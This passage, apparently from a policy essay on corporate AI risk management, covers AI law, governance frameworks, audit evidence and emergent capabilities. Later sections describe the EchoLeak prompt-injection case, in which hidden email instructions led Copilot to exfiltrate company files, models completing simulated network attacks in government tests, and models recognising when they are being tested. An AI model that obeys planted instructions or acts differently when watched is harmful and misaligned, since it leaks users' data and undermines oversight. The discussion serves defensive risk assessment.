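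The defence also adds little protection for a company that never intended to discriminate, because the law punishes only intentional discrimination. NIST's framework may be more useful for answering the attorney general's questions. After a consumer complaint, the office can ask about a system's purpose, data, outputs, performance measures, known limitations and monitoring. A company following the framework should already have written all of this down.

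### One set of papers

These laws ask different questions, but the answers overlap:

| Who asks | What they ask | What the company shows |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and the SEC | Did the company disclose its material risks? | The risk factors in its annual report |
| Shareholders suing in Delaware | Did the board oversee the central legal risks? | Board minutes and the reports that directors received |
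| Federal prosecutors | Was the compliance programme well designed, and did it work? | Risk assessments, test results and training records |
| The Texas attorney general | What does the system do, and how did the company find the violation? | Descriptions of the system, tests and internal reviews |
| The Colorado attorney general, from 2027 | Did people receive notice, an explanation and a review? | Notices, system versions and records of changes |

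A company could build a separate procedure for each row, but adopting one framework, listing every AI system and keeping the results is cheaper. The law firms' advice also supports this approach. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Expects Companies to Minimize Risk of AI Blunders, Misconduct* (2024) advises companies to answer the Justice Department's questions in a documented risk assessment. Baker Botts's advice on criminal law recommends those questions to executives, boards and compliance officers. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that under the old Colorado act, a company could have demonstrated reasonable care through a programme consistent with NIST's framework.

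Some of the advice survived the act's repeal. In *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, Shook, Hardy & Bacon told clients that the state had moved away from "papering defenses through assessments and risk frameworks", but still recommended auditing the list of AI systems and keeping records for three years. The firm said many companies had probably already adopted procedures for the old law and would now have to decide whether to keep them as good governance. Some companies may therefore still have risk management programmes they set up for a defence that never took effect.

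### When companies' own practices become the standard

In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman drew on decades of research on employment discrimination to explain how such programmes can change the law itself. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but left the term largely undefined. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended these measures to other employers, often exaggerating the legal danger of doing without them, until they were normal in large companies. Judges then began to treat the measures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations a law governs help decide what it means.

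She and her colleagues tested the last step on about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges deferred to such structures more often over time. In 1998 the Supreme Court made part of this deference official by allowing employers a defence in some harassment cases. Employers had to have taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and the employee had to have unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. A policy and a complaints office became the usual way to show such care.

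Much of this resembles what has happened with AI. "Reasonable care" was vague, and the risk professions already had frameworks that could define it. Colorado's and Texas's lawmakers put those frameworks into statutes before judges had decided many cases. The law firms' broad readings of the Texas defence also fit the theory, although they overstate the law's protection rather than its threat. Since NIST lets each organisation set its own risk tolerance, a court that accepted compliance with NIST as reasonable care could end up accepting a risk limit the company chose for itself.

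Edelman's employers invented their own procedures, whereas a government agency wrote NIST's framework after public consultation. A more serious difficulty is that the final step in her theory depends on judges, and there is little sign of it for AI so far. Colorado's lawmakers removed the defence before any court could apply it, and specified in the new act that complying with it does not excuse breaking other laws. The tribunal in the Air Canada case found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but the case does not show whether extensive risk assessments would have helped the airline. For now, Edelman's theory fits lawyers' and legislators' responses to AI better than judges'.

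### What a safe harbour buys

The argument for such defences, known as safe harbours, is that they encourage companies to make efforts the state could not enforce directly. In Colorado, for example, an office with extra staff equal to 0.4 of one employee cannot inspect every hiring system in the state. Ohio's lawmakers used this reasoning in 2018, when they gave companies with a recognised cybersecurity programme a defence against some claims after a data breach. They described the law as an incentive for voluntary improvement rather than a minimum standard.

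A defence can also remove a reason not to look for problems. Suppose, using made-up figures, there is a 30% chance that an employer's hiring system breaks a law with a penalty of $1 million. If the employer never tests the system, the attorney general has a 5% chance of discovering a violation, so the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.05 × $1 million = $15,000. A test costs $10,000 and leaves a record. Even if the employer repairs the system, the record raises the chance that the attorney general discovers the past violation to 15%. The expected penalty rises to $45,000 and the total cost to $55,000, leaving aside repairs, so an employer that cares only about money will not test.

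Now suppose lawmakers excuse any violation that a company finds and repairs. Testing costs $10,000 in total, less than $15,000, so the employer tests. The state gives up only the penalties, and applicants get a system that obeys the law.

But if adopting a framework on paper is enough for the defence, and the paperwork costs $5,000, the employer will buy the paperwork and skip the test. Applicants still face a 30% chance that the system discriminates against them, and the attorney general can no longer punish the employer if it does. The result therefore depends on what the law requires for the defence. Colorado's repealed act required a company to find and cure the violation as well as follow a framework. The Texas act requires a company at least to find the violation, but under the broader reading that some law firms gave their clients, the paperwork would be enough.

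## What risk management handles well, and how much of it is paperwork

A company under legal pressure to manage its AI can spend money on tests, documents or both, and outsiders often cannot tell which it chose. This section discusses the tests first, because enterprise risk management is well suited to much of what goes wrong with companies' AI.

### Everyday failures

Risk management works best on problems that recur, are visible to the company, and cost it money. Repeated incidents provide the data to score the risk realistically, and the cost gives somebody a reason to act on the score. The chatbot error on the made-up airline's risk register meets these conditions because many customers ask the same question, some complain, and the airline pays.

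Leaks of confidential data often meet these conditions too. If staff paste customers' records into an unapproved chatbot, the company can provide an approved one, block the others and monitor its network for further cases. When a supplier replaces the model behind a product, a company with an up-to-date inventory knows which departments use the product and can retest it there.

Declining accuracy is perhaps the easiest failure to catch. Suppose a bank's complaint sorter is right 95% of the time, and staff check 200 of its decisions every week. They raise the alarm if they find 17 or more errors, which happens by chance about one week in forty when accuracy hasn't changed. If accuracy falls to 90%, they have roughly an 80% chance of noticing in the first week and a 96% chance within two. Staff can do this without knowing how the model works. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries*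 (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues more generally that managing the risks of a black box need not be as complicated as the box.

The commentary also recommends that AI developers have their risk owners meet regularly as a committee, as financial firms do, and use outside auditors as well as internal ones.

Biased scoring fits the method less well. A company can measure bias only by comparing results between groups, and a rejected applicant rarely learns how others fared. The applicant also bears most of the loss unless a law shifts it to the company. AI Frontiers turns to environmental risk assessment instead of ERM for harm to society at large, such as a terrorist's use of AI to develop a bioweapon.

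### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument for treating AI as something familiar is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They reject the view of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They argue that people can and should keep control of AI, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

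Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on distinguishing several processes. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models. Companies then turn the methods into products, other organisations decide to adopt them, and the new tools slowly change how people work. Different things limit the speed of each step. A model can therefore improve a great deal in a year while its effects on the economy take decades, which gives institutions time to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing share of people's work.

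"AI as Normal Technology" favours resilience, meaning the ability to absorb and recover from harm, over measures that assume superintelligence would be hard to control. It argues that such measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal. It presents this as a worldview and a median expectation, without attaching probabilities.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their thesis and made it more conditional. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. The original essay had rejected scenarios of a sudden take-off, but in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan said the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity. One could come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development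 of better AI. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but is not very worried about it. The condition matters to risk managers because an annual review assumes that next year will be much like this one.

The thesis also supports corporate risk management less directly than its title suggests. Wiring codes, inspectors, insurers and product standards helped make electricity reasonably safe, along with careful factory managers. A technology can be normal for society and still need much more than an entry in each company's risk register. The argument also doesn't count against regulating today's harms. A review of the essay in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, notes that the argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

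### Old weaknesses, faster attacks

Computer security provides some of the best recent evidence for the ordinary approach. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on security, has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers combined hacking software designed for security testing with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. But they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. The agency judged that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, as CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

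The pace has changed. The agency's head, Richard Horne, warned that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at a scale "that was once unimaginable" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Defenders are also finding more of these weaknesses. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month.

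AI can make an existing control too slow by speeding up attacks. Suppose a company learns of ten serious flaws a month in its software and repairs each after 30 days. If attackers need 40 days to exploit a flaw, every repair comes in time. If AI cuts that to 10 days, each flaw is open to attack for 20 days, and about seven are open on an average day (10 × 20/30). The company could close the gap with the same control, but it would have to repair flaws within 10 days, three times as fast as before. Someone reading a risk register that lists only "software is patched monthly" would not see the problem.

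The finding describes the attacks the NCSC had seen by November, most of which used tools that anyone could get. On 1 December the agency published a more urgent post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which warns that progress in the most capable models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Good practice was still nearly enough in November, but a company cannot assume it will remain so.

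### Leashes instead of guardrails

If companies know their own systems best, the law can require them to manage the risks without dictating how. Coglianese, a law professor, and Crum, a computer scientist, recommend this approach, called management-based regulation, for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025). They compare fixed rules to guardrails, which work only if the regulator knows where the road goes. AI has too many uses, and they change too quickly, for a regulator to know this. For example, a ban on using race in a model may achieve little if the model can infer race from postcodes, and it may stop developers from checking for discrimination.

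Coglianese and Crum propose that the law require companies to take steps much like those in NIST's voluntary framework and to keep their plans up to date. Regulators or outside auditors would inspect the work. They would still allow fixed rules for well-understood dangers, such as one requiring a chatbot to mention a crisis line when a user asks about self-harm.

Coglianese and Crum's example of a fatal accident shows the promise of the idea, but also that a plan can list a control that will not work when it is needed. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Arizona detected a woman crossing a dark road 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but failed to classify her correctly. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have asked for more testing at night. Perhaps so, but the car already had a control, a human driver who was supposed to take over, and she was allegedly watching television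 on her phone.

The approach has a better record in other fields than most AI governance has. Coglianese and Crum cite Lori Bennear's 2007 study of US states that required factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. Bennear compared about 31,000 plants over time and found larger falls in toxic releases where such laws applied, though the effect seemed to fade after about six years. Coglianese and Crum also cite a 2017 study in which Minor and Parrett found fewer illnesses from juice after US regulators required producers to analyse and control the hazards in their processes.

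These results show that compulsory planning can change outcomes as well as paperwork. They apply only partly to AI, because regulators can count pounds of toxic chemicals and cases of food poisoning but have no comparable measure for many of AI's harms. Coglianese and Crum themselves warn that without continued oversight companies may "go through the motions".

### Does ERM improve results?

ERM in general has been around long enough for researchers to look for its effects. Bromiley and colleagues, who found the evidence inconclusive in 2015, reviewed studies that used quite different signs of ERM:

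| Study | Sign of ERM | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Beasley and colleagues, 2008 | A company hires a chief risk officer | No significant share price reaction overall, though some firms had one |
| Gordon and colleagues, 2009 | How well ERM fits the company | The effect on performance depends on the fit |
| Hoyt and Liebenberg, 2011 | Signs such as a chief risk officer | Insurers with ERM had a higher market value, by roughly 20% |
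| McShane and colleagues, 2011 | Standard & Poor's rating of an insurer's ERM | Value rises with the rating, then levels off |

The main difficulty is that companies choose whether to adopt ERM. Suppose 60 of 100 profitable companies adopt it, but only 20 of 100 unprofitable ones do, and ERM has no effect on profits. Three-quarters of the adopters will then be profitable (60 of 80), compared with a third of the others (40 of 120). Most of the studies did not correct for this. But ERM may help mainly in a crisis, so profits in quiet years could understate its value.

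*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) did examine a crisis, and its results are more encouraging. It scored large US banking groups on how strong and independent their risk functions were. Groups that scored higher before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. The risk functions may not have caused this, because cautious banks may be more likely to appoint powerful risk officers. But the scores reflect the standing of the people who challenge risks, which a company cannot raise by adding entries to a risk register.

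Even risk registers that people fill in honestly are likely to understate uncertainty. Bromiley and colleagues cite research in which business managers gave ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer, but the ranges contained it between 42% and 62% of the time. Bromiley and colleagues also describe how doubts disappear as a judgement moves up a hierarchy, so a board may see a firm score that the original analyst considered a guess.

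### After the policy is written

Evidence on ERM for AI is thinner and mostly covers what companies do, not the results. McGrath, Hevner and de Vreede (2024), in *Managing Ethical Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Business Applications*, surveyed people with some responsibility for AI at US organisations that develop it and have at least 100 employees. They screened 2,047 people from an online panel and got 206 valid responses. They distinguished ethical principles, such as fairness, from the practices meant to implement them.

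| What the organisation had done | Share of the 206 |
|---|---|
| Documented its AI principles | 70% |
| Trained staff in the principles | 57% |
| Enforced and monitored the principles | 42% |
| Defined practices to apply them | 58% |
| Built the practices into daily work | 32% |
| Enforced and monitored the practices | 30% |

Most organisations had written something down, but fewer than a third enforced the practices needed to put it into effect. Nearly all had some structured way of managing AI risk, usually the technology department's own process (150 organisations). Seventy-five used company-wide ERM, including 33 that used both. Larger organisations were not clearly more likely to use ERM for AI.

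McGrath and colleagues conclude that ERM for AI ethics has four gaps: principles do not become practices, periodic reviews miss changes that continuous monitoring would catch, companies give economic risks more weight than ethical ones, and they have no remedy ready when they find a problem. The survey supports the first conclusion well. The other three rest more on the literature and the researchers' reasoning, since the survey did not measure how quickly companies caught problems or how they weighed money against ethics. The researchers also propose an extended ERM framework designed to fill these four gaps. The respondents described their own employers, which may do less than their staff believe.

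A later survey found a similar gap between having a policy and checking that staff follow it. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* covered 600 organisations that had suffered a breach. Of those with an AI governance policy, only 34% regularly checked for AI tools that staff were using without permission. This check is among the simplest controls a company can run, and without it an inventory of AI systems lists only what people have chosen to report. Organisations that have suffered a breach may have weaker controls than others.

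### New York's hiring audits

New York City offers a rare chance to see what companies do when the law requires a specific test. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates for jobs or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit results.

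The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found 18 audit reports (from fewer than 5% of the employers) and 13 notices. The title refers to the other 373 employers, because nobody could tell whether they were complying. The law covers a tool only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge this for themselves. An employer without a report may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may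 have decided that its tool falls outside the law.

Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results had good reason to drop the tool or decide that the law did not apply to it. The study did not measure whether any audit made hiring fairer.

The city did little to find out more. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces the law. The department had received only two complaints, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools were misdirected. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

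The law is weak partly because of how it was drafted, so the results do not show that audits are ineffective in general. They suggest that management-based regulation of AI would need to specify who decides whether a system is covered and require an inspector to check that decision.

### Protecting the record

The gap between documents and practice is consistent with Power's argument in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), a lecture to accountants, that organisations of all kinds were devoting more and more of their effort to secondary risks. For an auditor, the primary risk is that a company's accounts are materially wrong, and the secondary risk is that the auditor loses money or reputation as a result.

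In Power's account, this happens without anybody acting in bad faith. The public and the courts look for someone to blame when things go wrong, so organisations build procedures that leave a trail for auditors. Staff then worry about being seen to break the procedure as well as about the danger itself, and they stop giving frank opinions that might prove wrong. Power gives the example of university references, which had become so bland that employers hired consultants to investigate candidates instead. Each rule may be reasonable, and following it defensively is rational for each person, but the combined effect is to deprive society of the expert judgement it needs.

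Power conceded that reputation may be a primary risk for a company whose main asset is its name. The lecture relies on examples rather than measurement, so it cannot show how far the drift had gone. Bromiley and colleagues recount that by 2009 Power had concluded that the risk management of everything had turned into the risk management of nothing.

In its published reply, the risk profession largely agreed with Power. Rowe, in *Is risk management dangerous?*, a column written soon after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, dismissed most criticism of risk managers as grumbling by those they restrain, but took Power's seriously. Rowe added the example of the year 2000 bug, which people feared would make computers misread the date. Companies spent heavily on testing, partly so that they could say afterwards, "Look, we spent £30 million." Rowe thought much of this money was wasted, because even places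 that had done little had no major problems. That judgement may be too harsh, since some of those places probably benefited from repairs that software suppliers had made for everyone.

Rowe differed from Power mainly in emphasis. Rowe blamed much of the defensiveness on courts and journalists, whom risk managers cannot control, and defended the purpose of the work, which is to make a company's choice of risks conscious and well informed. Both wanted organisations to learn from failures instead of looking for culprits, and to admit openly that some risk always remains.

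Several findings about AI fit Power's argument. Power predicted that risk reports would settle into standard, defensive wording, and many companies' AI disclosures read that way. McGrath's respondents documented principles far more often than they enforced practices. The law firm that described Colorado's repealed act as a matter of "papering defenses" used nearly the same language as Power's lecture. Edelman's theory that courts come to accept such documents as proof of good conduct explains why companies can benefit from producing them.

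Other evidence points the other way. When McGrath and colleagues asked which AI risks worried people most, 44 of 105 respondents named poor accuracy or reliability, and lack of human control came second. Both are primary risks. The respondents chose from a list the researchers supplied, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that people who work with AI may worry about different things from the lawyers who draft annual reports. The bank that samples 200 decisions a week is also managing a primary risk, even if it keeps the results partly for its examiners.

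A file can therefore look the same whether a control works or is only documented. The number of times a review led a company to change, delay or abandon an AI system would help show the difference, but neither the surveys nor the New York study measured this. Coglianese and Crum suggest another source of evidence, a compulsory central system for reporting AI incidents. They base the idea partly on a US aviation scheme that lets people report dangerous behaviour by pilots anonymously, which removes some of the fear of blame that Power described.

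## Capabilities that appear after the risks were assessed

A company that tests its AI every week can still miss a danger, because it tests for the risks it identified at the start. Risk managers who follow COSO, ISO 31000 or NIST identify risks by asking what a system is for, what it does and how that could go wrong. These questions suit a credit scorecard because it will not later turn out to have other capabilities, such as writing software.

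A general-purpose language model has no fixed list of uses or functions. Its behavior depends partly on the instructions people type, the software they connect to it and the updates its vendor installs, all of which can change after the risk assessment.

### How an assessment goes out of date

A hypothetical insurer approves a language model in January to summarise claimants' letters. Its risk team lists what could go wrong with a summary, such as a missing fact or a leaked address, and adds controls for each.

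In March a claims handler asks the model which letters sound dishonest. The software has not changed, but the insurer now has a system that influences whom it investigates and could discriminate in ways a summary hardly could. In June the IT department connects the model to staff email and shared files so that it can find missing documents. In September the vendor replaces the model with a newer one under the same product name, while the risk register still lists the system's use as summarising letters.

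Connecting a model to other software can create a danger that neither has alone. *The Infinite Surface* (Yee-Sobraques, 2026) describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that came to light in 2025. Researchers showed that an attacker only had to send an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant would follow them, collect sensitive data from the targeted company's files and send it out through Microsoft's own domains, without anyone clicking on anything. A risk team that assessed the assistant's email access and file access separately could have found both acceptable.

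### The dispute over emergent abilities

The insurer could have foreseen most of these changes. An ability that even the developer did not expect is harder to foresee, and researchers have argued since 2022 about how often such abilities appear.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that they excluded abilities that improve steadily with size because anyone can predict these by extending the trend. Their examples included multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, according to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026). On such tasks, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved rapidly. Also in 2022, Ganguli and colleagues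 argued that this was a safety problem, since dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly as developers built larger models.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric. If researchers mark a five-digit sum only as right or wrong, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3% (0.5⁵), and one that gets each digit right 90% of the time scores 59%. The score rises almost twentyfold even though accuracy per digit has not quite doubled. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the jumps mostly turned into smooth curves when researchers instead measured the probability the model gave to each correct piece of text.

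The metric was only part of the explanation. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which sharp jumps remained even with continuous metrics. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models of the same size can also split into a group that does well at a task and a group that does badly, depending only on random choices made in training. A researcher who trains one model of each size may therefore see a smooth curve or a sudden jump by chance.

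Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models to see what happens when a capability suddenly appears. They used Pythia, a family of research models saved at many points during training, with ten training runs for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs at the two largest sizes learned it, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. When a model did learn the task, the probability it assigned to the right answer stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between one saved version and the next.

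The model's ability jumped when it acquired the right attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it uses to predict the next one. When the researchers copied these patterns into the version saved just before the jump, most of the ability appeared there too. Their largest model was tiny by current standards, so the experiment shows that abrupt learning happens but not how common it is in frontier models.

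Whether an ability appears suddenly or gradually matters less to a risk manager than whether anybody looked for it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some researchers call an ability emergent just because nobody explicitly trained the model to have it, and gives legal reasoning as an example. Such an ability can grow steadily for years without appearing on a company's risk register. The paper also mentions an argument that many emergent abilities arise because larger models make better use of examples in the prompt. If that is right, what a model can do depends partly on how a user asks, and no assessor can try every way of asking.

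### Smooth progress, sudden results

Schaeffer's finding is more reassuring to a researcher, who can switch to a smoother metric, than to a company that cares about the all-or-nothing result. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated attack on a company network that takes 32 steps. Suppose a model has the same chance of success at every step and a single failure ends the attack:

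| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

The table is only an illustration, because real models can try again after a failure and real steps differ in difficulty. Between its second row and its last, the model's success rate on each step rises by 9 percentage points, and the whole attack goes from rarely succeeding to being likely to succeed. A company that tracked only completed attacks would see almost none until late in this process. It would get more warning from the average number of steps that models complete, which the institute also publishes.

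Averages over many tasks can hide sudden changes too. If a model acquires 1,000 skills over two years of updates, and each skill goes from useless to reliable at a random moment, its average score rises almost steadily, by about four points a month. Someone who watches only one skill may see no progress for 17 months and then find that the model has it. The average score shows how many skills the model will probably gain next month, but not which ones.

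### A yearly review in 2026

A hypothetical company reviews its risk register every year on 31 March. In 2026, one row covers the risk of an AI system breaking into the company's network without human help. The company knows of no such case, so it scores the likelihood as 1 and the impact as 5. Multiplying them gives a risk score of 5, well within the board's limit of 9.

That score was defensible. A warning had come the previous November, when Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations. According to Yee-Sobraques, the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, but people still stepped in at four to six points per target. No publicly released model had yet completed the institute's 32-step attack, The Last Ones, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

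The evidence behind the score then changed within weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 March | The company scores the risk at 5 |
| April | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | A newer version of the same model completes it in 6 of 10, and a second simulation in 3 of 10 |
| 10–13 November | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beats the institute's hardest network, Zero Energy, in 12 of 12 attempts |
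| 1 December | The institute publishes the Zero Energy results |

The company's next review is on 31 March 2027.

The April test was fairly easy by later standards. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones as an attack that would take a person about 20 hours. The institute gave the model access to a small, weakly defended network with no active defenders, and did not penalize it for actions that would set off alarms. The model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

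The May result reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) shows that an update can make a model more capable without changing its name. With only ten attempts each, chance could explain the difference between three successes and six. But the newer version also completed a simulation that neither the earlier version nor any other model had completed.

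The institute meant its Zero Energy cyber test to last. It spent five months building the simulated network with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's NCSC reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network follows many standard defensive practices, and its builders did not plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing to complete the test. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released only in July, failed every time. Thesis9 reports that the two Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, something the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks.

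The test conditions limit what the company can conclude. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran without the cyber safeguards that apply in public use. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching or responding. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A set-up mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so they in effect started with a foothold, though without login details.

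The danger may be greater than the results suggest. Thesis9 reports that the institute thinks the models can probably do more than it has shown.

The company could raise the likelihood to 3, for a total of 15, which would oblige it to act. The old likelihood score of 1 is no longer justified, but the test does not show what should replace it, because nobody knows how often attackers will have such a model or how well it would work against defenders who respond. The yearly timetable makes this worse, because it leaves the old total of 5 in place for almost a year after the April result and for four months after the December one.

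Expert forecasters were surprised too. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and that by February it had shortened this to 4.7 months. Between yearly reviews, capabilities grow 2.8-fold at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and another model then beat the faster trend by a wide margin. According to Constantin, the institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote after the Zero Energy test that it had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer".

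### A fault in the method or in its use

A defender of risk management could say that this company used the method badly, since ISO 31000 does not tell anyone to wait a year. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, offer a way to test that defence. They reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, following the order of the ISO standards from planning to mitigation. At every stage they looked for problems that frontier AI leaves unsolved and named the people best placed to work on them, but deliberately proposed no solutions.

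They also sorted the problems into three classes. The table gives an example of each class and the number of problems they list under planning, where an organisation sets the scope, objectives and criteria, and under analysis, where it estimates how serious the risks are.

| Class | Example | Planning | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists or engineers do not agree | How to keep capability tests valid as models improve | 0 | 5 |
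| Frontier AI does not fit the established method | Where one system ends and another begins | 5 | 4 |
| The method is sound but people do not apply it well | How to include foreseeable misuse | 5 | 2 |

The defence is therefore about half right for planning. Better practice would solve some of the problems, but others require a change to the method. The counts are only a rough guide because the list is not meant to be complete, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that a short list may mean researchers have barely explored an area.

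The findings on scope explain much of the insurer's trouble. NIST and ISO already expect organisations to look beyond a system's intended use, but most do not systematically list the ways people could misuse it. Even diligent organisations have little guidance, because methods for anticipating misuse are immature for systems whose abilities depend on prompts and connected tools.

A deeper problem is defining the system's boundary. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to determine whether it is a provider, producer or customer of AI, but a company that adapts a bought model and builds it into its own product may be all three. There is no standard way to list what such a system depends on or who is responsible for each connection, and the EchoLeak flaw arose in a connection of this kind.

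Ziosi and colleagues find that the usual techniques for identifying risks also work less well for AI, because engineers developed them for bounded and predictable systems. In a hazard and operability study, for example, engineers combine a property, such as the flow through a pipe, with words such as "no", "more" and "less" to find departures from the design. For the insurer's model, this would identify missing or overlong summaries but not an ability to find security flaws, because that ability is not a departure from summarising letters.

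Assessors can instead start from a harm, such as the theft of customers' medical records, and work back to its possible causes. This doesn't require a list of the model's functions, but somebody still has to think of the harm. Published lists of AI risks can help, although Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning that such lists may look more complete than they are. Databases of past incidents have a similar weakness because they rely on voluntary reports and tend to contain incidents that attracted publicity.

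Testing the model directly helps, but it can underestimate what the model can do, because testers may give it less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. In the April test, for example, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on how much text it could process. Some models also show signs of recognising a test, which makes their results weaker evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

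### What risk managers can do about it

Risk managers can address much of this without a new profession. They can monitor AI continuously, reassess it whenever the model changes, and limit what it can access.

Monitoring works well for detecting new uses inside the company. If the insurer logged prompts and somebody read a sample each week, it would probably notice within a month that claims handlers were asking about dishonesty. But a log records only what people have asked the model to do, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has tried. According to Ziosi and colleagues, outside data on where and how organisations use frontier models are also limited and come largely from voluntary reports and surveys.

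Reassessing AI after every model change, as COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI recommends, would have dealt with the insurer's September update, but it takes a lot of staff time. A company that has 40 uses of AI and tests each for two days after each of six updates a year would need 480 working days annually, or more than two full-time employees. It will probably test only the important uses, which is reasonable as long as it knows which uses have become important.

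The rule also has a gap, because it applies only to models the company itself uses. The company with the yearly review may have no contract with OpenAI, but the Zero Energy results are still relevant to its risk of a break-in. It could close much of this gap by reviewing a risk whenever a public tester reports a large change. The NCSC's warning to all organisations on 1 December would have been an obvious occasion for such a review.

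Limits on access are the best protection against unpredicted abilities because they do not depend on a list of abilities. US bank supervisors have largely relied on such limits since they left generative AI out of their model guidance. Yee-Sobraques recommends working out what each AI tool can reach before installing it, testing the connections for leaks, and measuring how quickly the company can contain an incident. An assistant that handles outside email but cannot open internal files could not have leaked them through EchoLeak, whatever instructions an attacker wrote.

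But access limits are security controls, and the Astra models defeated a well-designed set of them. They did so because the institute had told them to attack and their safeguards were off, so an office assistant would not necessarily do the same. The result still means that a company has to judge its barriers against the ability of the model behind them, and reconsider them when that ability grows. The institute also granted too much access by accident during set-up, and if specialists in testing dangerous models can make that mistake, an ordinary IT department can too.

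Some in the profession doubt that surprising abilities need special treatment. Yee-Sobraques, who has worked in risk management at banks and insurers for 25 years, classes "emergent behavior" as a product development problem, along with false statements and declining accuracy. She considers these operational rather than systemic risks, and expects the industry to resolve them eventually through standardisation, as it did with earlier technology. She worries more about how AI speeds up and disguises attacks of every kind.

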